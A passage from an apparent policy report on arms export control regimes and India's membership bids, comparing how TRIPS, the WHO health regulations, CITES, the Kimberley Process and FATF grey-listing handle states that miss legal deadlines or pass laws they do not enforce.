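India's missile controls were in order by 2015, but its first attempt to join the MTCR failed. Italy blocked the application that October, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. Bauer and colleagues point out that Italy objected because of an unrelated bilateral dispute. The members admitted India eight months later, and by October 2017 Italy's prime minister was publicly supporting closer Indian involvement in the other three regimes.

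Bauer and colleagues suggest that the end of the dispute with Italy may have helped India join the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, as may the fact that China, which opposes India's entry to the NSG, belongs to neither. China does not belong to the MTCR either, so the NSG is the only regime in which it has a vote, and the only one India has not joined.

Membership brings fewer commercial benefits than one might expect. The MTCR states that it gives a member "no entitlement to obtain technology" from another, and its guidelines apply equally to exports to members and non-members. Rajagopalan and Biswas expected membership to put India in a better position to negotiate for sensitive goods and to mark it as a like-minded partner. Membership also gave India a say in future changes to the control lists and a veto over later applicants.

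### Why the Nuclear Suppliers Group remains closed

The Wire reported that India applied to the NSG in a letter dated 10 May 2016 and Pakistan a few days later. Neither belongs to the NPT, which recognises only five nuclear-weapon states. India tested its first nuclear device after the treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons.

NSG members disagree about whether the group's rules require NPT membership. The rules list being party to the treaty, or to an equivalent agreement, among the "factors taken into account". Rajagopalan and Biswas argue that a factor is not a mandatory criterion, so the members could admit India if they agreed to. Bauer and colleagues, however, describe NPT membership as a requirement. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* reports that China's ambassador in Vienna called it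 "one of the prerequisite factors" in June 2016. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, had written to doubtful members that month to ask them not to block India.

South Africa, Norway, Brazil, Austria, New Zealand, Ireland and Turkey joined China in upholding the objection at the June 2016 meeting in Seoul, according to diplomatic sources cited in Business Standard's *India's NSG dream hits the Great Wall of China*. Some may have wanted to protect the NPT more than to keep India out, because admitting a nuclear-armed state that never signed the treaty could weaken the incentive for others to stay in it.

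The NSG then tried to write criteria for admitting states outside the NPT. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group in 2015, consulted the members and produced a draft in late 2016. Pakistan called it "clearly discriminatory" because it would have let India in and kept Pakistan out. China wanted the members to agree on a rule for all non-NPT states before discussing any single application. The United States supported India's application but not Pakistan's.

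The NSG's June 2019 meeting ended without a decision on India's and Pakistan's applications, and both were still pending in November 2024 (Hibbs, 2024, *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*). In January 2026, the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) noted that the support of most members is not enough because the group decides by consensus. The NSG's list for 2025–26 has 48 governments, the same number as in 2017, and does not include India.

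In 2025 India's parliament passed the SHANTI bill, which makes it easier for foreign nuclear companies to enter the Indian market. The bill may give supplier countries a stronger commercial reason to support India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), but several of them, including the United States, France and Russia, already supported it. EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* still identifies China's opposition as the main difficulty.

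### Has India enforced its controls since it joined?

According to the public record, India has kept its laws up to date, but there is little public evidence of how strictly it applies them. The Permanent Mission of India to the United Nations' *Report of India on the implementation of Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2023) describes a yearly revision of SCOMET to match the lists of all four regimes, including the NSG. By then, the inter-ministerial group included 13 ministries and agencies and was meeting every month to consider licences. India had also held many seminars for exporters and universities, and it chaired the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2023.

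India kept legislating after it had joined. In 2022 parliament amended the 2005 act to ban the financing of prohibited weapons activities and allow the government to freeze assets. In 2020 the 1540 Committee had already credited India with a ban on such financing, based on its laws against money laundering and fundraising for terrorism. The amendment suggests that India thought those laws left a gap.

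India's report gives no figures for licences granted or refused, goods seized or people prosecuted. According to the report, the 2022 review of Resolution 1540 found India's measures consistent with the Committee's assessment matrix, but this is weak support because those matrices do not measure compliance. Rajagopalan and Biswas called the Indian system "rigorously implemented" in 2016, but they described laws and procedures rather than cases.

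Trade with Russia is a hard case for the Wassenaar Arrangement because Russia is also a member. The founding text leaves transfer decisions to the "sole responsibility" of the exporting state, and members notify one another of transfers and refusals only when the buyer is outside the arrangement. An Indian licence to sell dual-use goods to Russia would therefore not by itself break the arrangement's rules, and Western members that objected would have to rely on their own sanctions or on diplomatic pressure.

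### Was the law necessary, and was it enough?

Legal changes were probably close to necessary for India to join three of the regimes. The Australia Group requires new members to control every item on its lists, and India's controls still had gaps in 2016. The Wassenaar members admitted India only after it revised its controls in 2017, and the MTCR members only after the 2013 and 2015 revisions. They might have admitted India without these revisions, but the American officials who promoted its membership treated the updates as important.

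The law was not enough, as China's experience also shows. China has built up its export control laws since the 1990s, and it applied to join the MTCR in 2004, pledging to follow the regime's guidelines. According to the Arms Control Association, the members rejected the application because they were concerned that Chinese entities were still supplying sensitive technology to countries with ballistic missile programmes, such as North Korea. China had tightened its controls and no longer sold complete missile systems, but the members objected to how the controls worked in practice.

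Rivalry with China may have played a part too. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* notes that the consensus rule lets one state delay new members for political reasons, and suggests a two-thirds vote for some decisions. Yet the NSG admitted China the same year China applied to the MTCR. Unlike India, China had joined the NPT.

Some European states also have the required law without belonging to the MTCR. The European Union's regulation on dual-use goods binds Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia, like every other member country, to the regimes' controls whether or not they belong to the regimes. The MTCR lists all three only as adherents, meaning states that follow its rules without being members. The list does not show whether they have applied to join, so they are weaker evidence than China.

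Mexico seems to have joined more easily. It is a party to the NPT, and it joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2011 and the NSG in 2012. This is consistent with the idea that good controls are enough when no member has a grievance against the applicant, although the dates alone do not show how complete Mexico's controls were.

Existing members do not always meet the standard. In 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to control certain software used to break into computers. The American government delayed applying the controls at home after its technology industry objected, even though members are supposed to control everything on the lists. The regimes cannot enforce their guidelines against members, so they lose most of their leverage over a candidate once it joins.

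## What happens when the deadline for passing the law is missed?

In most regimes, the members set a later date. The World Trade Organization has postponed its intellectual property rules for the poorest countries three times, most recently to 2034. The World Health Organization gave states up to four extra years to build their defences against epidemics, but most of them still did not meet the requirements. Members of CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, can stop trading with a state that has no adequate law, but they have repeatedly extended the deadlines. The Kimberley Process, which certifies rough diamonds, was stricter. In 2003, after a final extension, it removed 20 states from the list of those allowed to trade, and five of them were back on it within ten weeks.

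Each of these four arrangements set dates by which states had to have certain laws or institutions, as the chemical weapons treaty did with its 2005 target, though none of the four restricts a dangerous technology.

| Regime | What a state must have | First deadline | Latest deadline | What a late state risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS (intellectual property) | Laws protecting patents, copyright and trademarks | Start of 2006, for the poorest members | 1 July 2034 | A complaint at the WTO, once the exemption ends |
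| International Health Regulations | Laws, laboratories and staff to detect and respond to outbreaks | June 2012 | June 2016 | No penalty |
| CITES | A law meeting four requirements | None in the treaty | Members have set and renewed several | A recommendation that other members suspend trade |
| Kimberley Process | Controls on imports and exports of rough diamonds, and secure certificates | 1 January 2003 | 31 July 2003 | Loss of trade with all participants |

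### Three extensions for the poorest WTO members

TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, took effect in January 1995. It exempted the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states, from most of its rules, according to IISD's *WTO Members Endorse Extended TRIPS Transition Period for LDCs* (2021). The exemption was due to end at the start of 2006. In 2005, members extended it to July 2013, and they later extended it to July 2021, according to Managing IP's *Poorest countries granted TRIPs extension* (2013). Two days before it would have expired, the Council for TRIPS's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021) extended it a third time, to 1 July 2034.

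A separate exemption covers patents on medicines. WTO members first granted it until 2016, and in 2015 they extended it to 1 January 2033.

Fibre2Fashion's *WTO members to extend LDCs TRIPS transition period till Jul 1 2034* (2021) lists the official reasons for the general exemption as the countries' economic, financial and administrative constraints and their need for flexibility to build a technological base. Incapacity is therefore only part of the explanation. EIFL (2021), which supports libraries in poorer countries, welcomed the latest extension because governments can write generous copyright exceptions without fear of sanction and avoid costly obligations. A country that imports most of its books, software and medicines may not want strict intellectual property laws even if it has the lawyers to draft them.

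The exemption applies to every least developed member regardless of its laws, so none of them has ever missed the deadline. There were 34 such members in 2013.

The 2021 extension ends early for any country that leaves the least developed category. The least developed countries had wanted the exemption to last as long as each of them stayed in the category, with no fixed end date, and the South Centre (2021), a think tank set up by developing countries, regretted that they got less. The countries' proposal makes sense if the problem is a lack of capacity, because a fixed date applies whether or not a country has become better able to run a patent office.

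### Health rules that most states did not meet

The International Health Regulations, which WHO members revised in 2005, require every state to be able to detect, assess, report and respond to outbreaks. Legislation is only one of the core capacities the regulations require for this, alongside laboratories, surveillance and trained staff.

States had until June 2012 to build the public health capacities required by the International Health Regulations. By then, 42 of 193 states had declared that they met the requirements, according to a WHO review committee, and 118 had asked for and received a two-year extension. More than half of the 42 were in the WHO's European region, and none were among the 47 states in its African region or the 11 in its South-East Asian region.

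The extension did not help much. By 2014 the number of states that had declared themselves ready had risen by only 22, to 64. Another 81 asked for more time, and 48 did not report. In 2015 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO members, gave those 81 states until 2016.

The second extension had stricter conditions. According to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, a government had to apply in writing at least four months before the deadline and explain the "exceptional circumstances" that had held it back. By May 2014, 21 of the region's 35 states had applied, and all but two of them had sent a plan for using the extra time (PAHO, 2014). Circumstances that affect most of a region hardly seem exceptional. The WHO does not seem to have been surprised, since in August 2013 it had already told European governments in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations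 (2005)* (2013) that many states might ask for more time.

According to the legal article *Failure of Core Capacities Under the WHO International Health Regulations*, around two thirds of states had still not put the required measures in place by the time of the Covid-19 pandemic, about the same share as in 2014. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2014 one counts governments' own declarations and the later one reflects levels of preparedness. Governments still score themselves every year and face no penalty for a low score or an overly generous one.

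### Fifty years of wildlife law

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) came into force in July 1975 and has 185 parties. It works through permits, so each party needs officials who can issue them and a law that punishes people who trade without one. In 1992 the parties set up the National Legislation Project, which checks each party's law and offers help improving it (CITES, *National Laws for Implementation of the Convention*, 2016).

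Flensborg, in *Implementing CITES in National Legislation*, a presentation by a member of the treaty's secretariat, lists the four requirements. The law must:

- name at least one management authority and one scientific authority;
- prohibit trade that violates the treaty;
- penalise that trade;
- allow officials to confiscate specimens that people have illegally traded or possessed.

The secretariat then puts each party in one of three categories. According to CITES (2025), Category 1 laws generally meet all four requirements, Category 2 laws meet one to three, and Category 3 laws meet none.

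The law must cover every species on the three CITES lists, including those that do not live in the country. It should also update automatically when the lists change, which many chemical weapons laws fail to do. Some governments have found it hard to get the authorities they name to coordinate, according to a CITES paper for the 2007 conference. The secretariat offers a model law in six languages.

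In May 2025, Flensborg counted 119 parties (64%) in Category 1, 46 in Category 2 and 19 in Category 3, plus one that had joined recently. The parties held their next conference in Samarkand from 24 November to 5 December 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report*, 2025). Unless a lot had changed since May, about a third of them still lacked a complete law when the conference opened, 50 years after the treaty came into force.

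The official figures may be slightly too low, because the secretariat has to agree its assessment with the government. For example, the secretariat analysed Bahrain's law in July 2023 and asked for clarifications. In February 2025 it and Bahrain still had to agree on a revised analysis that might put the country in Category 1.

The parties to CITES have repeatedly set deadlines. A 2013 decision asked parties in Categories 2 and 3 to adopt adequate measures by a committee meeting held in January 2016. The deadline applied only to those that had belonged to the treaty for more than five years, and those with less than 20 years' membership could plead exceptional circumstances. In 2019, according to a later CITES conference paper, the parties again urged those in Categories 2 and 3 to submit their laws, this time by a meeting held in March 2022. CITES's *National Laws for Implementation of the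 Convention* (2023) records that at the end of 2022 the parties asked for the laws "as soon as possible".

Unlike the WHO, CITES can penalize a country whose law remains inadequate. Its Standing Committee, which supervises the treaty between conferences, can recommend that all parties suspend commercial trade in listed species with that country. Djibouti and Somalia are among the countries that have faced such recommendations.

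The threat that other parties will stop buying matters more to a country that earns substantial income from timber or reptile skins than to one that exports few listed species. The Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2026) cites the secretariat's estimates that legal trade between 2016 and 2020 was worth about $1.8 billion for listed animals and $9.8 billion for listed plants.

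### The diamond list of 2003

Governments, campaigners and the diamond industry created the Kimberley Process to stop rebel groups from funding wars with rough diamonds. Like the export control regimes that India joined, it is a political agreement, not a treaty. It started on 1 January 2003, before some countries had the laws or facilities to apply it, according to the head of the industry's federation of exchanges, quoted in JCK's *WFDB Welcomes New Deadline for Kimberley Process Implementation* (2003).

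In April 2003 the Kimberley Process participants agreed on what they called a final extension. A committee of seven participants, two campaign groups and an industry body would examine each applicant's documents, and the chair would publish the confirmed list on 31 July. *New List of Kimberley Process Member Countries* (Rapaport News, 2003) reports that participants could trade rough diamonds with unlisted countries only until 31 August.

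The list had 40 names. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1536/2003* (2003) names the 20 states that were removed from the previous list. Other counts are slightly higher, probably because they include states that were not on the previous list. For example, IDEX Online's *23 Countries Did Not Make The KPCS List* (2003) adds Bulgaria, Estonia and Romania.

Fifteen of the 20 have since returned. The dates below come from later European Commission regulations, the Kimberley chair's report in the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 24 novembre 2004, adressée au Président de l'Assemblée générale* (2004), LegaCarta's treaty database page *The Kimberley Process*, and the Kimberley Process' *Gabon*. The last row compares the 2003 removals with the Kimberley Process' *List of Participants* (2026).

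| When they returned | States |
|---|---|
| September to November 2003 | Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil, Ghana, Togo |
| 2004 | Norway, the Czech Republic, and Cyprus and Malta as new members of the European Union |
| 2007 to 2013 | Turkey, Mexico, Swaziland (now Eswatini), Cameroon, Mali |
| 2018 | Gabon |
| Not on the 2026 list | Algeria, Burkina Faso, North Korea, the Philippines, Tunisia |

### Did the threat speed up the laws?

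The threat of losing trade probably sped up legislation in countries that sold diamonds. Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sierra Leone had just come out of civil wars, and all three met the July deadline. Brazil and Ghana, which also mine diamonds, missed it but qualified by November. By October 2004 the participants accounted for more than 99.8% of world production, according to the Kimberley Process chair's report.

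So a weak government can pass a law quickly when an important export depends on it. But the Kimberley Process required much less than the health regulations did. A government could qualify with a set of trade rules and a secure certificate, whereas it takes years to train epidemiologists and equip laboratories. Governments also had plenty of warning, because the Kimberley negotiations lasted more than three years. The speed of the Kimberley laws therefore does not show that the WHO could have got similar results by threatening trade.

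The threat did not always work either, even on countries with a diamond industry. Lebanon had about 50 cutting and polishing factories. The chair put it on the 2003 list by mistake, before it had the necessary law, and removed it on 1 April 2004. Parliament had passed a bill, but President Emile Lahoud vetoed it, reportedly because parts of it were unclear. *Lebanon Dropped from Kimberley Process* (2004), in the campaigners' newsletter *Other Facets*, cites press reports that he wanted to block a diamond business belonging to the prime minister's son. Lebanon did not return until September 2005, according to the European Commission (2005). Lebanon had enough people to draft a law, but a political dispute delayed it.

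### Did the threat produce sound laws?

The 2003 Kimberley Process membership list was based on documents alone. Amnesty International's *Kimberley process finally agrees membership list but lack of monitoring undermines credibility* (2003), a joint statement by campaign groups, criticized the committee for not assessing how governments were applying their rules. Ian Smillie of Partnership Africa Canada pointed out that laws against theft and human rights abuse already existed and had not stopped the trade in conflict diamonds.

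The Republic of the Congo got onto the Kimberley Process's list of participants because it had passed the required regulations, but a review mission in May 2004 found that its controls were inadequate and poorly enforced, according to Global Witness' *Kimberley Process Gets Some Teeth* (2004). Diamond World's *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP* reports that the country was exporting more than 100 times as many diamonds as experts thought it could produce. The chair removed it in July 2004, and the participants readmitted it after it had convinced experts that its controls were tighter.

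The Kimberley Process could act against the Congo because its participants had agreed in October 2003 to review one another. Review visits are voluntary, but eight participants had hosted one by October 2004. The chair's report also says that national authorities had seized dozens of illegal shipments and that most of these cases had led to prosecutions. This is a better sign than a count of laws, although the report comes from the scheme itself and does not name the countries.

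Removal did not cut a country off from the diamond trade completely, because countries outside the scheme could still legally trade with one another. For example, Global Witness (2005) found from Lebanese customs data that Lebanon had imported rough diamonds worth $156 million from the Republic of the Congo.

### Who bore the cost?

Nine of the 20 states that lost their place in 2003 were African. Only two of the nine, Ghana and Togo, had returned by the end of 2004, compared with seven of the other eleven. This suggests that the rule was harder on poorer countries, but how much they lost is unclear. Many of the slowest to return probably sold few diamonds, so they had little reason to hurry. The harm would have fallen mostly on miners and dealers, who could not control when their parliament passed a law.

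Some of the 20 were rich or middle-income countries. Norway could have drafted the rules in time, but it did not qualify until 2004. Similarly, under the health regulations, 32 of the 55 states in the WHO's European region, which includes many of the world's richest countries, did not declare that they had met the 2012 deadline.

### The case for extensions and the case against

Extensions are a fair response when a state is trying to comply but needs more time. CITES, for example, gives new members several years before its deadlines apply. A penalty does not supply the money or staff that a health ministry lacks, and it may make things worse by cutting the country's income. Excluding a state can also harm the other members. An outbreak in a country without laboratories can spread to its neighbours, so expelling that country from the WHO would make little sense.

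The opposing argument is that each extension makes the next deadline less believable. A finance minister who has seen three extensions of TRIPS has little reason to pay for a patent office before 2034. Governments that use the extra time get no reward, and the others can ask for more. Experience with the health regulations seems to support this, since only 22 more states declared themselves ready during the first extension, and 81 asked for a second.

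But those figures would look much the same if the states had been trying and failing. States also got too little help during the extra time. In meetings in late 2012 and early 2013, health officials from dozens of countries told the WHO that they needed specific technical assistance they were not getting. The rich countries that missed the deadlines are better evidence that some governments gave the task a low priority.

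The Kimberley Process also extended its deadline. Its final extension was different because governments knew when it would end, who would check their documents and what they would lose. States could also rejoin after the deadline, so one that passed its law in September could be back on the list within weeks. Lists of countries with weak money-laundering controls put pressure on governments in a similar way, by making it harder for their banks to do business abroad.

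This kind of pressure works only on states that want the benefits the regime can withdraw. Algeria, Burkina Faso, North Korea, the Philippines and Tunisia have been outside the Kimberley Process for more than twenty years, and there is little sign that the diamond ban has given them a reason to return.

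## Do states enforce the money-laundering laws they were pressed to pass?

States mostly do not enforce their money-laundering laws, by the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the body that presses states to pass them. A group of governments set up the FATF in 1989 to write common rules against money laundering, and it marks countries on both their laws and their results. Across 120 countries and territories, the average pass rate was 76% for legal requirements but only 21% for results (FATF 2022).

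FATF rates states separately on technical compliance, meaning whether they have the required laws and institutions, and on effectiveness, meaning whether those laws and institutions produce the intended results. The OPCW and the 1540 Committee offer no such comparison, because they mostly track which laws states have. FATF restricts money rather than equipment, so it is not a technology control regime, but its rules also cover the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

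### Two sets of marks

More than 200 countries and territories have made a political commitment to follow FATF's 40 Recommendations, which are not a treaty, but FATF had only 39 members in 2022. Most of the others belong to one of nine regional bodies that use the same evaluation method. *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting* (Morris, Howell and de Koker, 2021) states that new applicants must do well in an evaluation before they can join FATF. Most countries, however, are evaluated without joining.

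The recommendations list what a state should have in place. FATF treats six of them as essential: laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, powers to freeze terrorists' assets, and requirements that banks identify customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Evaluators mark each recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, and the top two marks count as a pass.

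The effectiveness marks cover 11 outcomes, including whether the authorities understand the country's risks, whether supervisors check banks, and whether prosecutors bring cases and courts confiscate criminal money. Each outcome is rated high, substantial, moderate or low, and again the top two count as a pass.

Officials from other governments evaluate each country. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes a team of about five, with at least one legal, one financial and one law enforcement expert. The team studies the country's laws and data, then visits for about ten business days. Drafting takes at least 27 more weeks, during which the team and the country try to settle their disagreements. FATF's full membership then decides the final text.

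### Getting onto the grey list and off it

Three times a year, FATF publishes a list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. Countries on it have committed to fixing their weaknesses swiftly, within agreed timeframes (FATF 2026). A separate blacklist names the few countries that do not cooperate or have made too little progress, such as Iran and North Korea.

In the fourth round of evaluations, which began in 2013, any one of these results could trigger a review:

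- failing marks on 20 or more of the 40 recommendations;
- failing marks on three or more of the six essential ones;
- low or moderate marks on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low;
- low marks on six or more outcomes.

FATF could review a country that had excellent laws but did not apply them. It could also review a country that refused to join a regional body, or one that a member had nominated because of a particular risk.

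The country then had a year to improve, and FATF gave priority to countries with larger financial sectors. If the country made too little progress, FATF agreed an action plan with its government, asked for a high-level political commitment and put the country on the list. To leave the list, a country must complete all or nearly all of its plan. Experts then visit to confirm that the reforms are under way and that the country has the will and capacity to sustain them.

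FATF changed which countries get priority in the next round of evaluations (FATF 2024). A country that meets the criteria for review now gets priority if it is a FATF member, is a high-income country with more than two banks, or has a financial sector holding more than $10 billion (previously $5 billion). The least developed countries do not get priority unless FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, and even then they may have two years to improve instead of one. FATF expects the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list during the round.

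These terms are too new to have had much effect. Lagarda and Verastegui put the start of the fifth round in late 2025 and expect it to take almost six years. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories in June, seven of them least developed countries: Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. The list also included Bulgaria, Kuwait and Monaco.

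Sub-Saharan Africa had more than half of the listed countries in early 2025, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), but only six of the 22 in June 2026. Its share fell partly because some countries finished their plans. Namibia, for example, left the list in June 2026 along with Algeria, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026).

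### The gap between law and results

FATF's 2022 stocktaking gives the following averages for the countries and territories it had evaluated since 2013.

| Group | Passing marks on laws | Passing marks on results |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

The 76% is probably an average of ratings, as FATF's chart describes it, rather than a share of countries, as its summary does. On that reading, a typical country passes on about 30 of the 40 recommendations. The figure was 36% in 2012, so governments have passed many laws in a decade.

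FATF's members, which are mostly large economies, do only a little better than the rest on laws but three times as well on results. Countries with fewer resources can evidently write or copy the required rules but find it much harder to run the system. Particular subjects show the same gap between laws and results. About half of the 120 had adequate laws on who really owns companies and trusts, but only 9% were applying them effectively. Only 10% supervised banks and other firms effectively.

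The gap between countries' technical and effectiveness marks looks somewhat wider than it is, because the stocktaking includes updates to only the technical marks. When a country passes a missing law, FATF can raise its technical mark within a few years. The share of countries with a pass on the recommendation about assessing risks, for instance, rose from about half at evaluation to 75% after follow-up. The effectiveness marks all date from the original evaluation. Some countries may have improved their results since then, but the figures would not show it.

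Many laws were also very new when the evaluators arrived. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two thirds had completed a risk assessment in the year before the visit, and about a third of those had done so in the last six months. FATF attributes some of the low marks to governments not yet having had time to act on their new policies. But it also says many countries take a "tick box" approach to adopting rules, and a government that finishes this work just before a visit may well be taking that approach.

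It will take years to get comparable figures from the fifth round. FATF has promised more frequent evaluations and more weight on results.

### South Africa from evaluation to removal

South Africa's case shows how much longer it takes to get results than to pass laws. In an evaluation published in October 2021, FATF gave the country failing marks on 20 of the 40 recommendations and moderate or low marks on all 11 outcomes. Either set of marks was enough to trigger a review.

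The government had about a year to avoid the grey list. In that time parliament passed two laws, which the president signed in December 2022. One amended several acts, including those on companies, trusts and non-profit organisations, mainly so that the authorities could find out who controls these entities. The other tightened the law on terrorism and its financing.

FATF put South Africa on the list in February 2023 anyway, with an action plan of 22 items. By late 2023 South Africa had raised 15 of its 20 failing marks on laws to a pass. The last items on the plan, which required a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of complex money laundering and terrorist financing, took until June 2025. FATF removed South Africa from the list in October 2025, after a visit by its experts.

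After the evaluation, South Africa took 14 months to enact the main laws and more than three and a half years to show that officials were using them. It has large banks, experienced courts and a specialised financial intelligence agency, so a low-capacity state would probably need longer for both.

### What listing costs

Any harm from the grey list comes from banks and investors, who may avoid a listed country or charge it more because checking its customers costs them money. The list itself does not formally restrict transactions.

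Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found a large effect in quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 mostly emerging and developing countries. Because gray-listed countries differ from others in many ways, Kida and Paetzold used a machine learning method called lasso to choose control variables from 2,842 candidates. Lasso keeps the variables that best predict either capital flows or listing, and an ordinary regression then estimates the effect of listing with those variables held constant.

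Capital inflows fall by an estimated 7.6% of GDP around the time of listing, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment and portfolio investment each fall by about 3% of GDP. About a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in the data suffered a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

This estimate may be too high. Missing data left only 28 listed countries in the main estimate, and the quarters around a listing made up about 0.7% of the observations. The estimate is also 4.8% when the window covers one quarter on either side of the listing, but 8.2% when it covers four. Kida and Paetzold acknowledge that other events may influence the wider window. They also found that money started leaving countries a few quarters before the announcement. Local investors may have expected the listing or been reacting to other problems that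 the control variables missed.

Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from what investors already knew. They used data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. In their main estimates, inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. When they compared flows just before and just after FATF's announcement, the drop was 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. These are serious losses for a poor country, but they are at most about a third of the IMF paper's estimate. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because banks are slow to restore relationships they have ended.

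Older studies found smaller effects or none. Kida and Paetzold's review includes a study of 38 tax havens by Kudrle, which found little systematic effect, and one by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, which found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer cross-border payments. The political scientist Julia Morse estimated a fall of around 15% in bank inflows, but her sample had only ten listed countries. When the analysis covers all 47 countries FATF listed in those years, the estimated fall is under 3% and no longer statistically significant.

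The economic effect of listing may also have changed over time. Morris and colleagues found the strongest links between listing and economic harm from 2008 to 2015, and some positive links, such as with stock market value, after 2016. By then FATF had restricted the grey list to governments that had agreed to an action plan, and investors may have come to expect that a listed country would soon leave the list.

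Listing probably reduces inflows, but by a few percent of GDP at most. The burden may fall more heavily on emerging and developing economies, where Lagarda and Verastegui found the effect concentrated. They also cite evidence that links listing to lower development aid, which matters more to low-capacity states than portfolio investment does.

### Does the threat speed up legislation?

Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that the list works because banks and investors use a credible international rating to judge which countries are risky, and governments competing for their money change policy in response. According to UCLA's summary of her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, banks in listed countries then lobby their own governments for new laws. This gives a technical bill the support of a powerful domestic group,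 which chemical weapons bills usually lack.

The threat of listing can work before a country is on the list, as it seems to have done in South Africa. Morris and colleagues report that governments have cited the likely economic damage to weaken opposition to reform, although for years most evidence for that damage was anecdotal. A parliament that expects serious damage may legislate quickly whether or not it is right.

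Changes to the Financial Action Task Force's grey list suggest that most governments respond to being listed. Of the 19 countries and territories on it in February 2021, only Syria and Yemen were still there in June 2026. Myanmar had moved to the blacklist in October 2022, and the other 16 had left. War is a more likely reason that Syria and Yemen remained than a shortage of legal drafters.

Barbados and Jamaica are among the 16. Both had to complete nearly all of a demanding action plan to leave the grey list, yet neither had reported any chemical weapons law to the OPCW by July 2025. Their legislatures could presumably have drafted and passed a much shorter statute on chemicals. Because both countries depend on foreign banks, they had far more to lose from the grey list than from an OPCW reminder.

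It is harder to say how much faster the list makes states legislate. The rise in passing marks from 36% to 76% coincided with a round of detailed evaluations, which would have prompted some new laws even without a list. And since 2016 the list has included only governments that have promised to reform, which might have acted sooner than others anyway.

### Do prosecutions and seizures follow?

States seldom enforce their money-laundering laws, on FATF's evidence. Its 2022 stocktaking found that investigations and prosecutions for money laundering and terrorist financing remain rare in most countries, especially in complex or cross-border cases, and that authorities recover only a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds. Convictions often do not match a country's main risks. For example, a country whose biggest problem is corruption may mostly convict small-time fraudsters.

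These findings cover all the evaluated countries together. They do not show whether listed countries prosecute more than similar countries that avoided listing, so they cannot establish the list's effect on enforcement. UCLA's summary of Morse's book says the pressure ultimately leads to "deep and significant compliance improvements", which fits the growth in laws better than the record of prosecutions.

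The conditions for leaving the list may explain part of the shortfall. Experts check that a country's reforms are under way and can be sustained, but the country does not first have to earn passing marks on the 11 outcomes. South Africa had to show more prosecutions to leave, which suggests that FATF can get action on enforcement when a plan requires it. But the pressure drops after removal, and the next full evaluation may be years away.

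### How far the effectiveness marks can be trusted

Anyone can check a technical mark by reading the statute, but an effectiveness mark depends on the judgement of a few visiting officials. The country negotiates over the draft, and FATF's members, who have their own political interests, make the final decision. However, all evaluators use the same published method, and the members' discussion is meant to keep marks consistent across countries. Members also do not mark themselves especially generously. They pass on less than half of the outcomes, and only 3% of members received the top mark for understanding their risks.

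Another objection is that the marks measure what governments do, not how much dirty money remains. A country can double its prosecutions without reducing money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise note that their results show that the list moves capital, not that it reduces crime. But criminals hide their money, so nobody has a reliable total to measure against. Prosecutions and confiscations, though imperfect, are better evidence than a count of laws.

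Critics also doubt that the system focuses on the right countries. Afronomicslaw (2024), a site on African perspectives on international economic law, points out that FATF has never listed Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan, which are among the top suppliers of financial secrecy. Much of the illicit money leaving Africa passes through secretive financial centres outside the continent. This criticism applies more to the list than to the evaluation ratings, although an evaluation that rewards well-staffed agencies could overrate a rich country that handles a lot of foreign dirty money.

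FATF's 2024 criteria partly address this by giving priority to its own members and to high-income countries. Tom Keatinge of the British think tank RUSI, quoted in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), wants FATF to go further and hold international financial centres to higher standards. In FATF's *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2022), the members admitted to "significant technical compliance deficiencies" in their own laws and promised to fix them during the next round of evaluations.

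## Why do states adopt laws they do not apply?

States often adopt laws they do not apply because foreign governments and donors reward passing a law more than applying it, since they can read the text but seldom see how it is used. Passing a law is also much cheaper than funding the inspectors and courts needed to apply it. Development researchers call one version of this isomorphic mimicry, in which a state copies the outward form of working institutions without their function. It could explain why countries do so much better on FATF's legal requirements than on results. But a law can also go unused because the state has no staff to apply it or no offenders to catch, and officials sometimes start applying a law they have ignored for years.

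### Where the idea comes from

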